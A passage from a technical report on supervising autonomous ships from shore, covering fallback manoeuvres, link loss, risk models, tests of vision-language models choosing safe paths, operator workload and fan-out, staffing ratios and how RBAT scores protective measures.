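Each failed step therefore leaves less time for the next. If the program gives each step a minute to work, four failed steps take four minutes. A ship drifting at 1 knot moves about 120 metres in that time, but one still travelling at 10 knots moves more than 1.2 kilometres. Close to the dock, the program may have to skip the gentler steps.

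In RBAT's grounding example, the ship holds position by itself when a timer runs out. Waiting for a person also takes time, so the timer has to leave enough time for any later steps. After step 5, the operator is supposed to act within a short time limit, but the sample chain has no automatic step if nobody does.

### Losing the link

If the data link fails, the operator cannot start any of the steps that depend on shore. The ship can then only steer clear, hold position or idle its thrusters (steps 1, 2 and 5). If it also loses its position fix, it cannot reliably hold position, and probably cannot reliably steer clear of charted hazards either. It is then left drifting, and from half a mile out it could reach shore in those 30 minutes.

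An operator could use the time to call a tug, if the ROC knew where the ship was. The ship itself needs at least one more automatic option, such as releasing the anchor. This would suit many coastal waters, as long as the software first checks the depth and waits until the ship has slowed down.

Links also often drop out briefly, and a ship that stopped at every interruption would become a hazard. One solution is for the ship and the ROC to exchange a short signal every second and for the ship to respond to missed signals in stages. After a few missed signals, it could switch to a second link. After a minute, it could slow down and stop taking on new tasks. Later, it would enter the fallback for that part of the route. In a traffic lane, the best fallback may be to continue to a planned waiting area, because other ships can more easily avoid a vessel that keeps its course than one that stops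 in front of them.

### A running estimate of risk

A fixed limit doesn't change with conditions, though eight knots may be safe on a clear morning and dangerous in fog among fishing boats. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving the ship's control system a model that keeps recalculating the risk as conditions change.

The model is built from a hazard analysis called STPA, which Leveson developed. The analyst draws the ship as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation. In the case study, software on an unmanned ship adapts a planned route to avoid obstacles. It could choose a route that passes too close to an obstacle, choose a safe route that the ship fails to follow, update the route too late, or not update it when it should.

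Utne and colleagues take the first of these, a dangerous new route, and find seven ways it could come about:

- another ship does something that the software did not predict;
- the software has the ship's own position or motion wrong;
- it has another vessel's motion wrong;
- it misidentifies an obstacle, for instance taking an iceberg for a cargo ship that will give way;
- it misses one of several obstacles;
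- every available route is unsafe;
- the ship cannot turn sharply enough to follow the route.

They then turn the analysis into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has several possible states and arrows show which factors influence which. For example, fog affects how well the software identifies an obstacle, which in turn affects how well it predicts what the obstacle will do. Each factor has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the factors that influence it.

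A tiny version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the ship detects obstacles late 1% of the time in clear weather and 10% in fog. A late detection leads to an unsafe route 20% of the time, and an early one 1% of the time. The chance of an unsafe route is then

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1.2% in clear weather, and

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 2.9% in fog.

If slowing down cuts late detections in fog to 4%, the risk falls to about 1.8%. The control system can weigh that reduction against the delay.

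Utne and colleagues suggest that the control system could use such a model either to respond to the present risk or to simulate several manoeuvres and choose the one with the best predicted balance of risk and cost. They see a forerunner in a tool on advanced ships that hold position with computer-controlled thrusters. The tool calculates whether the ship could still stay in place after losing any one thruster or part of its power supply, and warns the crew if it could not. However, it assumes static conditions and does not estimate risk.

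The model's probability tables are difficult to fill in. Utne and colleagues list six inputs for predicting what another vessel will do, and the states they suggest for these inputs give 972 combinations. There is little accident data on autonomous ships, so experts would have to estimate many of the probabilities. The 2020 paper leaves the tables blank and does not validate the model.

It is also unclear how much risk the program should accept. IMO's guidelines propose a limit of one death per 10,000 crew members a year for new ships. This yearly limit doesn't determine whether a program should accept a higher risk for ten minutes to reach shelter before a storm. Utne and colleagues consider it a major challenge to translate yearly criteria into limits for a control system.

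Later work turned the idea into a working controller. The controller in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) accounts for both risk and operating cost. In a case study, it could change the ship's machinery setup, control mode and speed. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) presents a way to turn a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem. It also notes that ships still need human supervisors.

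Despite its name, a supervisory risk controller may not be a supervisor in RBAT's sense. If it chooses the ship's speed, it is performing part of the task. If it detects traffic with the same sensors as the navigation system, it will also miss any vessel those sensors miss. Its main benefit is probably keeping the ship out of situations where a separate supervisor would have to intervene.

### The Danish design

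*Autonomous Surface Vessel with Remote Human on the Loop* (2021), by Danish researchers Kjeld Dittmann, Mogens Blanke and colleagues, describes a system in which onboard software and a remote operator together fulfil an officer's watchkeeping duties under the STCW Convention. The software handles routine sensing, assessment and navigation, and the operator can step in when a situation requires a person. In RBAT's terms, the system combines software supervision with a human mode, and which one applies depends on who decides to intervene.

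Danish work from 2020 by Peter Nicholas Hansen and colleagues treats encounters between ships as a *discrete-event system*, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves to another only when a defined event occurs. A simplified supervisor might have the states "under way", "giving way", "waiting for the operator" and "holding position". Its events would include a lost link, an expired timer or an operator's command.

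Listing the supervisor's states and events makes gaps easier to find. With four states and five events, there are only 20 combinations, so a reviewer can check that the program has a sensible response to each. A designer working from a long list of separate rules might overlook a case such as the link dropping while the ship is waiting for the operator. The method still depends on the sensors reporting the right events. If they miss another ship, the supervisor will stay in the "under way" state and act as if that ship were not there.

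### Testing the supervisor

Critics of software supervision argue that rules written in advance cannot cover what nobody foresaw. Combining systems with different designs helps when one notices what another misses, but their designers may have overlooked the same problems. Better testing can find some of these gaps before the ship sails.

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. For a small supervisor, a computer can check every state the program can reach. It could prove, for example, that the rule at the start of this section always orders the ship to hold position after 10 seconds outside the corridor. The proof would assume that the calculated position and the corridor are correct, so the ship could still run aground if two sources agreed on the wrong position or if someone had drawn the corridor across a shoal.

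Simulation can test the supervisor together with the rest of the ship. Engineers can turn a requirement into a score, such as

*ρ* = min over time of [*d*(*t*) − *d*_safe]

where *d*(*t*) is the distance to the nearest ship and *d*_safe is the smallest distance allowed. A positive score is a pass, and a score close to zero is a narrow one. In 2022, Tobias Torben and colleagues published a method that uses scores like this to choose the next simulation. A statistical model estimates the score for situations that the computer has not yet tried, and directs the search to those where a failure seems likely or the estimate is uncertain. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023) likewise combines the design of a risk-based controller with a method for verifying it.

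The search matters because random testing is slow. A system has to pass about 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of situations the simulator can produce. If the simulator doesn't include towlines, the system can pass every test and still steer a ship between a tug and the barge it is towing.

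### Recognising hazards that nobody listed

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. It is trained on a vast amount of material, so it may correctly interpret a towline or a diver's flag even if the ship's designers never thought of it. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model could choose a safe manoeuvre after an alert, while the ship waits for an operator.

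When an alert arrives, ordinary software finds the water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that keep clear of everything else. The model receives the image with the paths numbered and can only pick one of them, or zero to hold position. The vessel then follows the path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model takes too long or gives an unusable answer, or if there is no clear path, the vessel holds position and notifies the ROC.

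Christensen and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 40 harbour scenes, ten each of a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and an unusual sign, such as a keep-out sign. The fires and signs were AI edits of real photographs. The models described the hazard, its implications and the right response, and another AI model scored each description from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human-written answer.

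GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting took 59 seconds and scored 0.87, only slightly higher than GPT-4.1, which scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The models handled fires and signs well but struggled with small, subtle hazards. The lowest-scoring quarter of answers included 64% of those about diver's flags, compared with 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy or clutter.

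Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them approved it. The best setup asked GPT-5 three times and took the majority answer, with each call taking about 16 seconds:

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the raters' favourites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, majority of three | 27 of 40 scenes | 19 of 40 |
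| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The model did better than the fixed rules, but with 40 scenes the margins of error overlap. In about a third of the scenes, it made a choice that the raters did not accept. The raters saw only the same single image as the model, so their judgement is an imperfect standard.

In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while holding course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The average gain was small, since a vessel can cover about 31 metres in a minute at 1 knot. In some scenes, the vessel ended up slightly closer to the fire.

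The team also ran the system five times on a real 5-metre vessel, with a diver's flag as the hazard. A person triggered each alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, and all five operators then took control and docked safely, although three had never driven a boat. That delay was tolerable for a small vessel starting from rest, but a ship moving at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres in that time.

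The handover was more gradual than the term "override" suggests. When the operator moves the joystick, the vessel combines both sets of commands:

*τ* = (1 − *α*)*τ*_machine + (0.5 + 0.5*α*)*τ*_human

Here *α* rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. At first the machine's command has full weight and the operator's has half. If the two commands are equal and opposite, the machine's prevails until *α* reaches one third. The gradual change smooths the transition and lets the vessel return to automatic control if the signal drops partway through. In an emergency, though, the operator might want full control at once.

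The system also depends on something else to raise the alert. Christensen and colleagues tried a faster monitor for this in a separate small test. A model describes each camera image in a sentence, and the monitor converts the sentence into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for 1,000 ordinary scenes. If even the closest match is too different, the monitor raises an alert. It caught all ten artificial hazards and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. At one image per second, that would be about 144 false alerts an hour, although many would come from the same scene and could be merged.

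These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be faster and better at spotting a small flag. It seems no one has published a repeat of the tests with newer models, or a trial on the water in which the system raises its own alerts.

Christensen and colleagues used models that run in the cloud, so a ship that lost its connection would lose both its hazard recognition and contact with its operator, and could only hold position. A faster cloud model would still depend on the connection. The researchers suggest trying smaller models that can run on board.

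## Workload and the number of ships per operator

Much of the commercial case for ROCs depends on fewer people looking after more ships. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) describes one company whose business model relies largely on cutting onboard crew costs, which the company estimates at 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes. If every ship needs its own operator ashore, much of the saving disappears. Shipping companies also have trouble finding officers. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, 2026) cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026.

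How many ships one person can safely supervise depends partly on the mode of supervision, because the modes create different kinds of work.

### Where the work goes

Active supervision requires constant attention, which an operator with several ships has to divide among them. An operator who splits an hour equally among three ships can watch each for at most 20 minutes, and switching between them reduces that time further.

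Man and Persson observed and interviewed 44 maritime professionals, mainly in Nordic ferry operations. Experienced mariners repeatedly raised the *carryover effect*, in which an operator assumes that what is true of one ship is also true of another. For example, after checking a ferry with a full battery, an operator might assume that the next ferry's battery is full too. At one ROC, a single workstation could have up to 13 screens.

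Short ferry routes also make the work uneven. A crossing may take 10 to 30 minutes, with little to do in the middle and a docking at each end. Participants expected operators to get bored and let their minds wander, as vigilance research would suggest. Some of the jobs they discussed do not exist yet, so the study is better for identifying difficulties than for measuring them.

Passive supervision involves little work most of the time and occasionally a great deal at once. Engineers on one hybrid ferry told Man and Persson that a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms simultaneously. Such peaks are not visible in an average workload. An operator who receives 16 alarms in an eight-hour shift averages two an hour, and has time to deal with each if they are evenly spread, but not if all 16 arrive within ten minutes.

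Software supervision reduces the operator's work during the voyage but creates work for other people before and after it. Engineers have to choose the limits, decide on a fallback for each part of the route, calibrate the sensors and test the program again after every update. Kvinnesland and colleagues want designers to treat the assumptions behind a risk assessment as safety requirements, because a protective measure may not work if an assumption it depends on is wrong. In their grounding example, whenever the voyage planning or navigation system changes, someone would have to check again that errors cannot spread between the two.

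Olsen and Goodrich describe the same hidden work in robotics in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A robot may run by itself for long periods and still take up much of its designers' time, because they have to keep re-engineering and reprogramming it. Olsen and Goodrich count this work as a form of interaction with the robot.

Identical ships can use the same supervisory program, which reduces the testing time per ship. If testing takes 600 hours, a fleet of 30 needs only 20 hours per ship. However, a mistake in the program also affects all 30 ships. If the program stops ships unnecessarily, an operator has to find out why and get each one moving again, so poor software supervision can produce the same sudden peaks in workload as passive supervision.

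### One ship or three

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few experiments to vary the number of ships. The 32 participants, either trained navigators or video gamers, supervised simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre on land (Veitch's dataset for the experiment, 2023) and stepped in if something went wrong.

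Each participant dealt with two events. The first was a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the participant. The second was a takeover, in which the participant had to detect the event and take control. The experiment varied five factors, with two settings for each:

| Factor | Settings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Navigators or gamers | Both groups had skills that transferred, and neither did better than the other |
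| Monitoring time | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to respond | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It supports the claim that supervising three ships is harder than supervising one, but an ROC could not use it to estimate how much performance would drop with three.

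The effect of the number of ships probably depends on how much time the operator has to respond. An operator who looks at three ferries in turn, for 10 seconds each, takes 20 seconds to get back to the first. A problem on that ferry could therefore go unseen for the whole of the shorter response window, but for only a third of the longer one. The experiment was not well suited to measuring such combinations, because five factors with two settings each combine in 32 ways, which left an average of one participant per combination.

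Everyone did the handover first, so the experiment also cannot show cleanly whether handovers or takeovers are harder. Participants might have done better at the takeover because they had practised once and knew that things could go wrong, or worse because they had been working for longer. Starting half of the participants with the takeover would have helped to separate these effects. Comparisons within one type of event, such as handovers with one ship against handovers with three, do not have this problem.

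The takeover tests active supervision, as RBAT uses the term. The handover is closer to a test of passive supervision, but the participants were already at their screens and had been monitoring the ferries for at least 5 minutes. An on-call operator who has to walk to the console would need more than 20 seconds to reach it, and perhaps more than 60.

The weak effect of monitoring time is mildly encouraging for short periods of active supervision, such as a port approach. It is little evidence about a four-hour watch, because the longest monitoring period was half an hour. The result for gamers suggests that ROCs might be able to recruit people without seagoing experience and train them, but 32 participants are too few to establish that the two groups are equally good. The simulated events also tested only a small part of a navigator's job.

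### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use a simple formula for the number of machines that one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich call this number *fan-out*:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

The neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably after the operator stops attending to it. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator then needs to spend on it. If a ship can run unattended for 40 minutes and needs 8 minutes of attention each time, the operator can attend to five other ships before returning to the first, so the fan-out is six.

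A ship that an operator steers directly has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. Designers can raise fan-out by making the ship need help less often or by making help quicker to give. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A ship at 5 knots takes twice as long to reach a hazard as one at 10 knots, but it also takes twice as long to deliver its cargo.

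Neglect time shrinks as the surroundings get more complicated. A ship might go unattended for hours in the open ocean but for only a minute at a harbour entrance, so a fleet's fan-out changes along the route.

The formula also makes several assumptions that do not suit ships very well. It treats the machines as identical and their tasks as independent, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) say their own model of multi-robot teams does. It also assumes that no two machines need attention at once and that switching between them takes no time.

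It also keeps the interaction time constant however many machines there are. Olsen and Goodrich expect this time to rise as robots are added, because the operator has to remember the state of more of them. If dealing with each ship in the example took 10 minutes instead of 8, the fan-out would drop from six to five.

Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure the fan-out and how long each robot stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from those. If an operator can keep six ships going and each stays active for 48 minutes per round of attention, the interaction time must be about 8 minutes.

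One way to measure fan-out is to give a person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working at a typical moment. This is reasonable for robots searching a field, where a neglected robot usually just wastes time, but a neglected ship may hit something. ROC planners therefore need to use the shortest neglect time they can reasonably expect, rather than an average.

More recent work suggests that the usual formulas overestimate fan-out even for robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets less accurate. In a study that compared the new model with the two most common ones, both older models overestimated fan-out.

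For example, an operator who does not trust a ship to run unattended for 40 minutes might return to it after 24. With 8 minutes per check, the fan-out is four instead of six. Better software would help this operator only if it also gave them good reason to wait longer. An operator with too much trust would leave the ship unattended for longer than 40 minutes, which seems efficient but means that a problem in the extra time could go unnoticed.

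### Six ships and one operator

The fan-out formula does not account for alarms that arrive while the operator is busy with another ship. Suppose one operator passively supervises six ships, each of which raises one alarm every 8 hours on average, and each alarm takes 20 minutes to handle. The six alarms take 120 of the 480 minutes, so the operator is busy 25% of the time.

With 460 minutes of neglect time and 20 minutes of interaction time, the formula gives a fan-out of 24 ships. An operator with 24 ships would have to work every minute of the shift. Since alarms arrive irregularly, some would have to wait, and the backlog would keep growing because the operator would have no spare time to catch up.

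Six ships are much more manageable, but alarms still overlap. If they arrive at random and independently, the other five ships raise an average of 5 × 20/480 ≈ 0.21 alarms during the 20 minutes that the operator spends on one. The chance of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−0.21) ≈ 19%.

More than half of all eight-hour shifts would include at least one such overlap. The same calculation for other numbers of ships gives:

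| Ships | Share of time busy | Chance that another ship calls during an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | None |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 13% | 8% |
| 6 | 25% | 19% |
| 12 | 50% | 37% |

An operator who is busy for only a quarter of the shift needs much of the remaining time free to respond promptly, though a manager may see the operator as underused. Filling that time with more ships or paperwork would make overlapping demands more common or more disruptive.

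The overlap matters mainly because the second ship has to wait. If the operator finishes a 20-minute job before starting the next, a ship that calls partway through waits 10 minutes on average and up to 20. Constrained autonomy has to allow for this wait. If the operator's maximum response time is normally 10 minutes, but the operator may first spend 20 minutes on another ship, the second ship has to stay safe for at least 30 minutes. At 10 knots, it would cover about 9 kilometres in that time. A third call could make the wait longer.

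The operator does not have to handle calls in order. If the first ship can safely hold position, the operator could leave it there and spend a minute finding out how urgent the second call is. The operator would then have to deal with two unfinished problems without confusing them.

Sharing ships among operators also shortens the wait. If two operators each have their own six ships, the operator is already busy for about one in four new alarms. If they share all twelve ships and either can answer any alarm, both are busy for only about one in ten. However, each operator then has to be familiar with twelve ships.

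Real ROCs use versions of this. Krogness reports a plan in which another remote crew takes over responsibility if several ships have trouble at once. At one ROC that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator monitors the rest of the fleet when a colleague is handling a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement might be fragile with a larger fleet. The backup operator also has to take on several ships at short notice, perhaps without having followed any of them.

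### When several ships call together

The 19% figure depends on the ships' alarms being independent, and bad weather can make them anything but. Say that fog closes in on an area where all six ships are operating, and that each then has a 50% chance of raising an alarm within the next 20 minutes. The chance that at least two call is

1 − 0.5⁶ − 6 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 89%.

In an ordinary 20-minute period, it is about 2%. On average, three of the six ships will call, creating an hour of work in 20 minutes. If this happens once a month, it adds only three alarms to the usual 540 or so, which hardly changes the operator's average workload, so a planner who looked only at that average would miss the problem.

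Traffic can also cause several ships to need the operator at once. A fishing fleet spread across a strait can trigger a collision warning on every ship passing through. If two ships supervised by the same operator meet, both may alert the operator to the same encounter, and the operator has to make sure that their manoeuvres are compatible.

Kvinnesland and colleagues list radio jamming, lightning and unexpected wind or waves among the outside events that can both cause a failure on a ship and disable its protection. The same events can affect several ships at once, especially if they are close together. Identical ships can also share a software fault, which an update or an unusual date might trigger across the fleet. A fault in the ROC could affect every ship at once, as well as the people who are supposed to help them.

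An ROC can reduce these risks by giving each operator ships in different regions, so that one patch of fog does not affect them all. But the operator then has to keep track of several local situations, and knowledge of one coast is of little use on another. Installing updates on one ship at a time would help with software faults, and reserve operators would help with almost any cause, if they are not already busy for the same reason. Planners should base the number of reserves on the worst hour they can reasonably expect.

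### Two ships and one port

Competing demands for an operator's attention are easier to predict with active supervision, because planners know roughly when each ship will need it. RBAT normally analyses one ship at a time, so analysts assessing a fleet have to judge how an incident on one ship would reduce the attention available for the others.

Kvinnesland and colleagues describe two ships that share one operator and need active supervision only when entering and leaving port. If both enter port at the same time, the operator will have difficulty following both. Analysts may then have to reject any protective measure that depends on active supervision during those phases, even if each ship might be safe enough when arriving alone.

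In the second version, the ships' arrivals and departures are staggered so that only one needs active supervision at a time. This is easy to arrange if the timetable is flexible, but the gap has to allow for delays. If each approach takes 40 minutes and the ships are due an hour apart, there are 20 minutes to spare. If the first ship is 15 minutes late and the second 10 minutes early, the approaches overlap by 5 minutes. The second ship then needs somewhere safe to wait, or the ROC needs a second operator.

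Staggering arrivals and departures gets harder as the fleet grows. If six ships each arrive and depart once a day at random times, and each manoeuvre takes 40 minutes, a given manoeuvre has about a 43% chance of overlapping with another ship's. A timetable can greatly reduce these overlaps, but tides, berths and customers' working hours tend to push ships towards the same times.

The third version uses passive supervision throughout, so no protective measure depends on the operator watching either ship continuously. This removes the conflict in the timetable only if alarms sound early enough and cover the failures the operator would otherwise have had to notice. Sounding them early enough is difficult close to the dock. The two ships could still raise alarms at the same time.

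A plan that works on a normal day can fail in an emergency. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe an ROC with two operators, who must each actively supervise at least two ships. If one ship needs an operator's full attention, the other operator must supervise at least three. The assessment is then no longer valid even for the ships that are still operating normally.

### Ratios on paper and at sea

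The best-known ratio in the research is MUNIN's six unmanned ships per operator. MUNIN's planners also assumed that each group of 30 ships would have a supervisor, a relief operator, an engineer and a captain. With the five operators, that makes nine people on duty for 30 ships, or about 3.3 ships per person. Comparing the six ships per operator with the crew of a conventional ship would be misleading because it leaves out the other four people.

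The ratio was meant for easy conditions. In MUNIN's *Final Report Summary*, unmanned ships operate autonomously only on the deep-sea part of the voyage, not in congested waters, and a team boards each ship before it comes into port.

The project also treated six ships per operator as a hypothesis to test. *D8.8 Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes three rounds of simulator sessions. The first two mostly presented one problem on one ship at a time. The project added the third in May 2015 to find out whether an operator could cope with simultaneous events. In its six scenarios, one or two of the ships raised several alerts while the operator had to deal with distractions such as radio calls.

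The participants generally managed well and found reasonable ways to prioritise, but simultaneous events demanded more of their attention. MacKinnon and colleagues called the result for two events at once "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data, and they provisionally kept the hypothesis. For the project as a whole, they concluded that the tests gave no reason to reject six ships per operator. The tests did not show that six is safe, and the researchers warned that more complex events might still overload an operator.

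The project rejected its hypothesis about remote manoeuvring, mainly because operators had too little time to get used to the ship's handling and the support system had limited functions. An operator who can monitor six ships may therefore still struggle to steer one.

More recent plans assign somewhat fewer ships to each person. One operator in Man and Persson's study envisaged two navigators and one engineer supervising four to six ferries. That is two to three ships per navigator, or 1.3 to 2 per person. Ferries dock far more often than ocean-going ships, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean planners have become less optimistic about the technology.

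The clearest figures from actual operations come from Massterly. *Shepherding the Fleet* (Advanced Maritime Technology Conference, 2026) describes the company as a joint venture between the Norwegian companies Wilhelmsen and Kongsberg Maritime. Massterly's project moves the chief engineer ashore. The ships are the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the grocery company ASKO's two electric vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*.

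In 2024, Kongsberg Maritime planned for one chief engineer to oversee all three ships and expected full approval that year, but approval took longer. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly received approval for one ship in July 2025 and for two ships per operator in October, and began a three-ship trial in February 2026. By June, SINTEF reported that all three were sailing without a chief engineer on board, with one overseeing them from shore.

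| Project | People ashore | Ships | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUNIN, 2015 | One operator, with shared support | 6 | Assumed, and tried in a simulator |
| Ferry concept in Man and Persson, 2026 | Two navigators and one engineer | 4 to 6 | Planned |
| Massterly, October 2025 | One chief engineer | 2 | Permitted |
| Massterly, 2026 | One chief engineer | 3 | Practised, starting as a trial |

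The Massterly figures show that regulators will accept one person supervising machinery on more than one ship, and that a company can work this way in daily service. They are not evidence that one navigator can safely supervise three ships. The bridge crews were still on board during the trial and could tell the engineer what they saw and heard. Kenneth Vestly, who worked the first three-ship shift, said that good tools help but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". Chief engineers also relied on alarms and monitoring systems before they moved ashore.

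Other companies already run vessels with nobody on board, but these are often small survey craft, and the companies seldom publish the number of vessels per operator. *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (OE Digital, 2025) reports that Norway has allowed the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* to work entirely by remote control without a support vessel. That permit concerns whether the vessel needs people nearby, not how many vessels one operator can supervise.

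In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026) writes that a small team ashore at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity can oversee several coastal surveillance vessels and intervene when necessary. He or she does not give the size of the team or the fleet. OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, uses qualified master mariners as remote pilots and keeps a continuous professional watch, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). Its new centre is meant to support several vessels in different places, but no number per pilot has been published. A continuous watch sounds like active supervision, which would limit how many vessels each pilot could supervise.

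The savings are still some way off for cargo ships. *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but Krogness reports that in July 2026 it still carried two people while awaiting final approval. The company that hoped to save on crew told Man and Persson that requirements to keep people on board undermine the main economic reason for an ROC.

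## How the supervision mode changes assessed risk

A company that wants fewer staff ashore must convince a flag state that its ships will still be safe enough. In RBAT, the supervision mode links staffing to assessed risk because it limits which protective measures an analyst may count, and the number counted helps determine the risk level.

### What goes into a risk level

An RBAT analyst assesses one scenario at a time, such as the cargo ship failing to slow down on its way into port. Kvinnesland and colleagues combine three ratings:

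- *Severity* is how bad the worst outcome would be if nothing prevented it. For human safety, it runs from a single minor injury to several deaths.
- *Exposure* is how often the ship meets the conditions that make the accident possible, such as nearby traffic or shallow water. It is low if they last for less than 1% of the operating time in that phase of the voyage, and high if they last for more than 10%.
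- *Effectiveness* is how well the available measures would prevent the accident.

Each exposure level has its own matrix, in which the analyst looks up severity and effectiveness to rate the risk Low, Medium or High. The owner must reduce a High risk whatever the cost. A Medium risk needs any further measures whose cost is proportionate to their benefit, and a Low risk needs no action.

The supervision mode mainly changes effectiveness, and its importance varies with the hazard. The harbour speed limit lowers the severity of a collision between the cargo ship and another ship, because at 5 knots people may be injured but deaths are unlikely. Hitting a small boat at that speed could still kill several people. The cargo ship meets kayaks less often than it meets other ships, but a kayak may not show up on radar. A radar-based alarm would then not sound, and an operator waiting for it would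 not know to intervene. Kvinnesland and colleagues note that the remaining risk may therefore be higher for the kayak than for the ship.

RBAT normally leaves out the probability that software fails, so it cannot calculate risk in the usual way, by multiplying an event's probability by its consequences. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023), a draft proposal to put RBAT into the MASS Code, adds that a program can fail under far more combinations of conditions than anyone can test. That draft rated risk by severity and effectiveness alone, while the current method also uses exposure.

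### Detecting trouble without an alarm

A measure can work only if someone or something detects the trouble. RBAT lists five ways for a supervisor to do this:

| How the supervisor finds out | Example on the cargo ship | Does it work if the performing agent gives no alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm from the performing agent | The propulsion system reports its own fault | No |
| Alarm from another supervisor | A separate program warns the operator that the ship is too fast | Only if that program can detect the trouble by a method further down this table |
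| Checks on the performing agent's data | The thruster controller notices that the navigation system has stopped sending commands | Yes, unless the data look normal but are wrong |
| Comparison of data from different agents | The satellite and inertial positions disagree | Yes, if the sources are independent enough |
| Independent observation of the result | The operator sees on camera and radar that the ship is approaching the quay too fast | Yes |

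In earlier versions of RBAT, analysts decided for each scenario whether the failure would raise an alarm. *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) now requires them to assume that it might or might not. Every independent measure must therefore be able to detect the problem even if the failed system raises no alarm.

Software can use any of the five methods. Analysts should count an active supervisor's comparison of cameras, radar and charts only once per scenario, however many screens the supervisor has.

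### Which measures count

Kvinnesland and colleagues set five criteria for a measure:

- **Functionality:** it would prevent the accident if it worked as intended.
- **Integrity:** it is available, in good condition and reliable in the expected circumstances.
- **Robustness:** it would still work after the event that caused the trouble.
- **Independence:** it does not rely on whatever has failed, or on another measure that may already have failed.
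- **Human involvement:** if it needs a person, that person can realistically do what it requires.

A measure either passes or fails each criterion. Early in a design, analysts often have to assume that a measure will pass, and somebody must check the assumption later. If analysts know that a measure fails a criterion, they remove it from the calculation and record why.

Independence is the hardest criterion to judge. If the cargo ship has three kinds of sensor that can trigger an emergency stop, but all three send their signals through the same controller to the same thrusters, together they may count as only one full measure. Two separate systems may also depend on the same power management system, or be in the same room, where one fire could destroy both.

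Measures are harder to count when one operator can carry out several of them. RBAT lets the analyst credit several measures to one operator, but no more than there are independent ways of detecting the problem. For example, an operator with one camera view might be able to steer away, hold position or drop anchor. These count as one measure because all three depend on someone noticing the danger on the camera.

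The limit applies when detection is the difficult part, as it often is in navigation. If the ship has obviously lost control, the difficult part is regaining it, and an analyst can credit several fallback states that involve the same operator, provided those states are independent of each other.

In RBAT, a software supervisor can normally count either as part of the built-in fault handling or in one independent measure, but not both, whereas a human supervisor can take part in all of them. Kvinnesland and colleagues make an exception for a measure that the ship uses so often in normal operation that the crew or operator would know if it stopped working. Its detection method must still be separate from the one in the built-in fault handling.

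### Counting up to a level

The number of measures that pass gives the effectiveness rating:

| Protection | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- |
| Little or no built-in fault handling | Low |
| Built-in fault handling only | Moderate |
| One independent measure as well | Medium |
| Two | High |
| Three | Very high |
| Four or more | Extremely high |

Built-in fault handling is rated Moderate at most because it usually handles a single broken part well but may miss a design flaw. Each independent measure must work regardless of what caused the unsafe condition. If a measure works for only some causes, the analyst may have to split the scenario and score each part separately.

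For a navigation problem on a ship with good built-in fault handling, the rules amount to

effectiveness = Moderate + min(*m*, *d*) levels,

where *m* is the number of measures that pass and *d* is the number of independent ways to detect the problem. The scale stops at four levels above Moderate. With three possible responses but only two ways to detect the danger, the rating is High.

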